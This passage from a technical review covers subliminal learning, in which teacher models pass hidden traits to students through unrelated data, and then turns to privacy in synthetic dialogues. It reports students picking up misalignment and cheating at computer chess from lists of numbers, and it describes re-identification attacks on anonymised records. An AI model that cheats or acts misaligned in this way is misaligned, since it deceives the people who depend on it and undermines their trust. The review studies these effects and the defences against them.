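Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher a short distance $\Delta_T$ away from them. On a given prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by

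$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two movements is then

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. It is zero only if the trait has no effect on the teacher's output for that prompt.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its liking for owls is $a$, and its output on number prompts is $2a+b$. In a teacher that likes owls more, $a$ is 0.1 higher, which raises its number output by 0.2. A student that starts from the original model and learns to match this output changes $a$ and $b$ in proportion to their influence on it, so $a$ rises by 0.08 and $b$ by 0.04. The student now likes owls more, although it trained only on numbers. In a model with a different starting point, the number output might be $-2a+b$. Matching the same 0.2 increase would then lower $a$ by 0.08,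 and the student would like owls less.

The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be after real training. Cloud and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on a small image classifier. Besides its ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9, the network had a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same parameters. It learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images that contained no handwritten digits, yet it could recognise digits afterwards.

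Experiments with different base models agreed with the theorem. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on the same model but not one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model).

### How later work has changed the picture

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of what the student learns. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to them can shift its behaviour. They found that the owl prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, nearly all the effect disappeared. Traits that a vector could not produce did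 not transfer. The same vector has different effects in different models, which would explain why transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect came from one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters. Baize's developers used this method. A LoRA's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change each part of the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the parameters. The effect was also fragile. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

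*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later corrected part of this claim. With about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, a student named cats 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time with a rank-1 LoRA. Full training also passed on the trait when there was far more data. The researchers reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so these are closer to worst cases than typical ones. Still, the result is awkward for developers of small assistants, who often choose LoRA because it needs less compute. Penalties that keep a student close to the original model, a common precaution against unwanted changes, also made the transfer stronger.

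The rule about shared base models now also needs some qualification. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested pairs of small models that differed in specific ways. They counted the training runs in which the student liked the teacher's animal more than in any control run.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
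|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| A Pythia and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was therefore real but usually small. In some of the strongest cases, the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had declined. Matching models no longer had a consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of the teacher's finished text.

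More complicated traits can pass between copies of one model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested several:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Answers to unrelated instructions | 44.1% correct | 26.6% after the original model's answers |
| Replying in French if the prompt has a female name | Lists of numbers | French in 23.5% of replies to female names | 0.0% for male names |
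| Cheating at computer chess | Lists of numbers | Cheated in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% after numbers from control teachers |

In the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely tokens. In the letter-counting experiment, the student learned only from the teacher's written answers, as it would when training on synthetic dialogues.

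Some evidence comes from material closer to science teaching. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teacher models misaligned on one type of task, such as medical tutoring, then trained student models on the teachers' responses to harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too, most strongly on the type of task where their teacher was misaligned. This happened even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored each token. However, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that medical prompts transmitted a preference less effectively than random numbers or gibberish did.

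For developers of scientific assistants, the main risk comes from self-training and from using one fine-tuned version of a model to teach another. TutorChat's student faced much less of this risk because its teachers were OpenAI models and it was not. Model names don't reliably show whether two models started from the same parameters. EMSDialog's teacher and students were all Qwen3 models, but they differed in size, so they could not have started from identical parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably did share a checkpoint, despite their different names.

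Choosing a teacher built on a different base model is the simplest protection, though the teacher's style may then fit the student less well, as TESSY's programming experiments showed. Filtering is harder. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens in each training example accounted for about 70% of the measured signal. The most effective filter in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) removed tokens that a teacher with a different trait would have written differently. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't easily build that comparison. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the trait, but tests it on only one 7-billion-parameter model. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, so it could miss one that appears only under certain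 conditions.

### Private details in source records

The privacy risk comes more from the source text than from the teacher. A developer has to protect the generated conversations if anyone else will see them, and also the student, which may repeat details it has memorised.

The usual first step is de-identification, which removes names, addresses, dates and similar details. It doesn't prevent linkage, in which someone matches the remaining details to a person or a source document. For example, if a synthetic dialogue describes an unnamed 58-year-old beekeeper who collapsed on a ferry after a wasp sting, one local news report could identify the patient. Linkage is harder to prevent when dialogues are grounded in real records. Ge and colleagues started from de-identified records for EMSDialog, but checking that every medical fact from a record appears in the conversation also preserves unusual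 combinations of facts.

Scientists can be identified from their projects. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes two attempts to identify the people in anonymised interviews that Anthropic released. One matched descriptions of research projects to publications and identified 6 of 24 interviewees. The other identified 9 of 33 scientists. A conversation generated from an unpublished grant proposal could reveal who wrote the proposal in the same way.

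Exact phrases can also reveal the source of a de-identified document. Lison and Anderson (2025) point out in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* that anyone with access to the original collection can search it for a distinctive phrase. Their program finds word sequences that occur in fewer than a chosen number of documents, and a language model rewrites those passages until a search no longer leads to the source. The method worked well on court cases and Wikipedia biographies.

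Simply asking a model to rewrite a record is less reliable. In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists rated from 1 to 5 the risk that someone could recognise the patient in a rewritten case. A score of 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider plausibly could. Plain rewrites averaged 2.80, compared with 1.54 for a method that first turned the case into a structured graph. *SynDocDis* (2026) goes further by giving GPT-4 only de-identified descriptions of the case, from which it writes discussions between physicians. The model has fewer private details to repeat, but also less information to keep it accurate, and clinical accuracy remained a weakness.

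### Measuring the leak

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) measures privacy risk by simulating an attacker who extracts clues from a case summary and ranks the people it might describe. This produces a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has only three people, the hospital should remove more details or withhold the summary. For comparison, Ontario's privacy regulator has used a risk limit of 0.09, or about one in eleven.

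Another test is to match each synthetic record to the real one behind it. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) did this for tables of data in which a program had built each synthetic record from one real record and its ten nearest neighbours. The attack found the right source for a third to a half of the records. With 100 neighbours, the rate fell to between 1% and 4%. A conversation written from a single patient's record isn't blended with other records, which could make its source easier to find, although its prose may be harder to match than a row of numbers.

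To test for leaks, a developer can also plant invented records, called canaries, in the private data before training a generator on it. If an attacker can tell from the generator's output which canaries were in the data, real records may leak too. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that synthetic text can leak a significant amount of information about its source data. It also found that strange strings make good canaries for testing a model directly, but poor ones for testing its synthetic text. The model memorises them in a way that an attacker can detect, but it rarely writes anything like them, so an audit that used only such strings could make the text look safer than it is. Even a good audit gives only a minimum estimate of the leakage, since a better attack might find more.

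### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit instead. It requires that adding or removing any one record should hardly change what a procedure is likely to produce. Let $M$ be the procedure, $D$ and $D'$ two datasets that differ by one record, and $S$ any set of possible outputs. Then

$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. If we ignore $\delta$, one patient's record can make any output at most 1.65 times as likely with a budget of 0.5, and at most 2.7 times as likely with a budget of 1. With a budget of 7 the limit is about 1,100 times, which is a weak guarantee on its own. Developers usually meet the requirement by limiting how much each example can change the model in a training step and then adding random noise.

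Training a student with differential privacy protects the records behind its training conversations from anyone who uses the student, but the conversations themselves may still contain a patient's history word for word. To publish the conversations, the developer needs to generate them with a differentially private method. Any student can then train on them without using up more of the privacy budget.

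Training a medical chat model with differential privacy can reduce its quality only moderately. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), perplexity was 19.95 without differential privacy and between 24.34 and 25.27 with it. Three LLM judges rated the complete private system, which had a privacy budget of 7, above the model without privacy (2.86 against 2.40). However, the private system had also gone through reinforcement learning, while the other model had only supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that differential privacy leaves quality intact.

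Private generation of text seems to involve a larger loss of quality. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) found that privately generated text was significantly less useful and less faithful than real data on five specialised datasets, especially under strict privacy budgets. In *SynBench* (2025), no method was best on every dataset, and one of the strongest in several settings produced unusable text on some datasets when the privacy budget was 0.5. Even without a privacy limit, synthetic text rarely matched real text as training data.

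The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has five separate notes and the budget is 1 per note, the budget for that patient is 5, which corresponds to a factor of about 150. Unpublished research is even harder to protect, because one result may appear in dozens of drafts, emails and slides. Unless the developer treats all the documents about a project as a single record, the procedure could reveal the result while still meeting the guarantee for each document.
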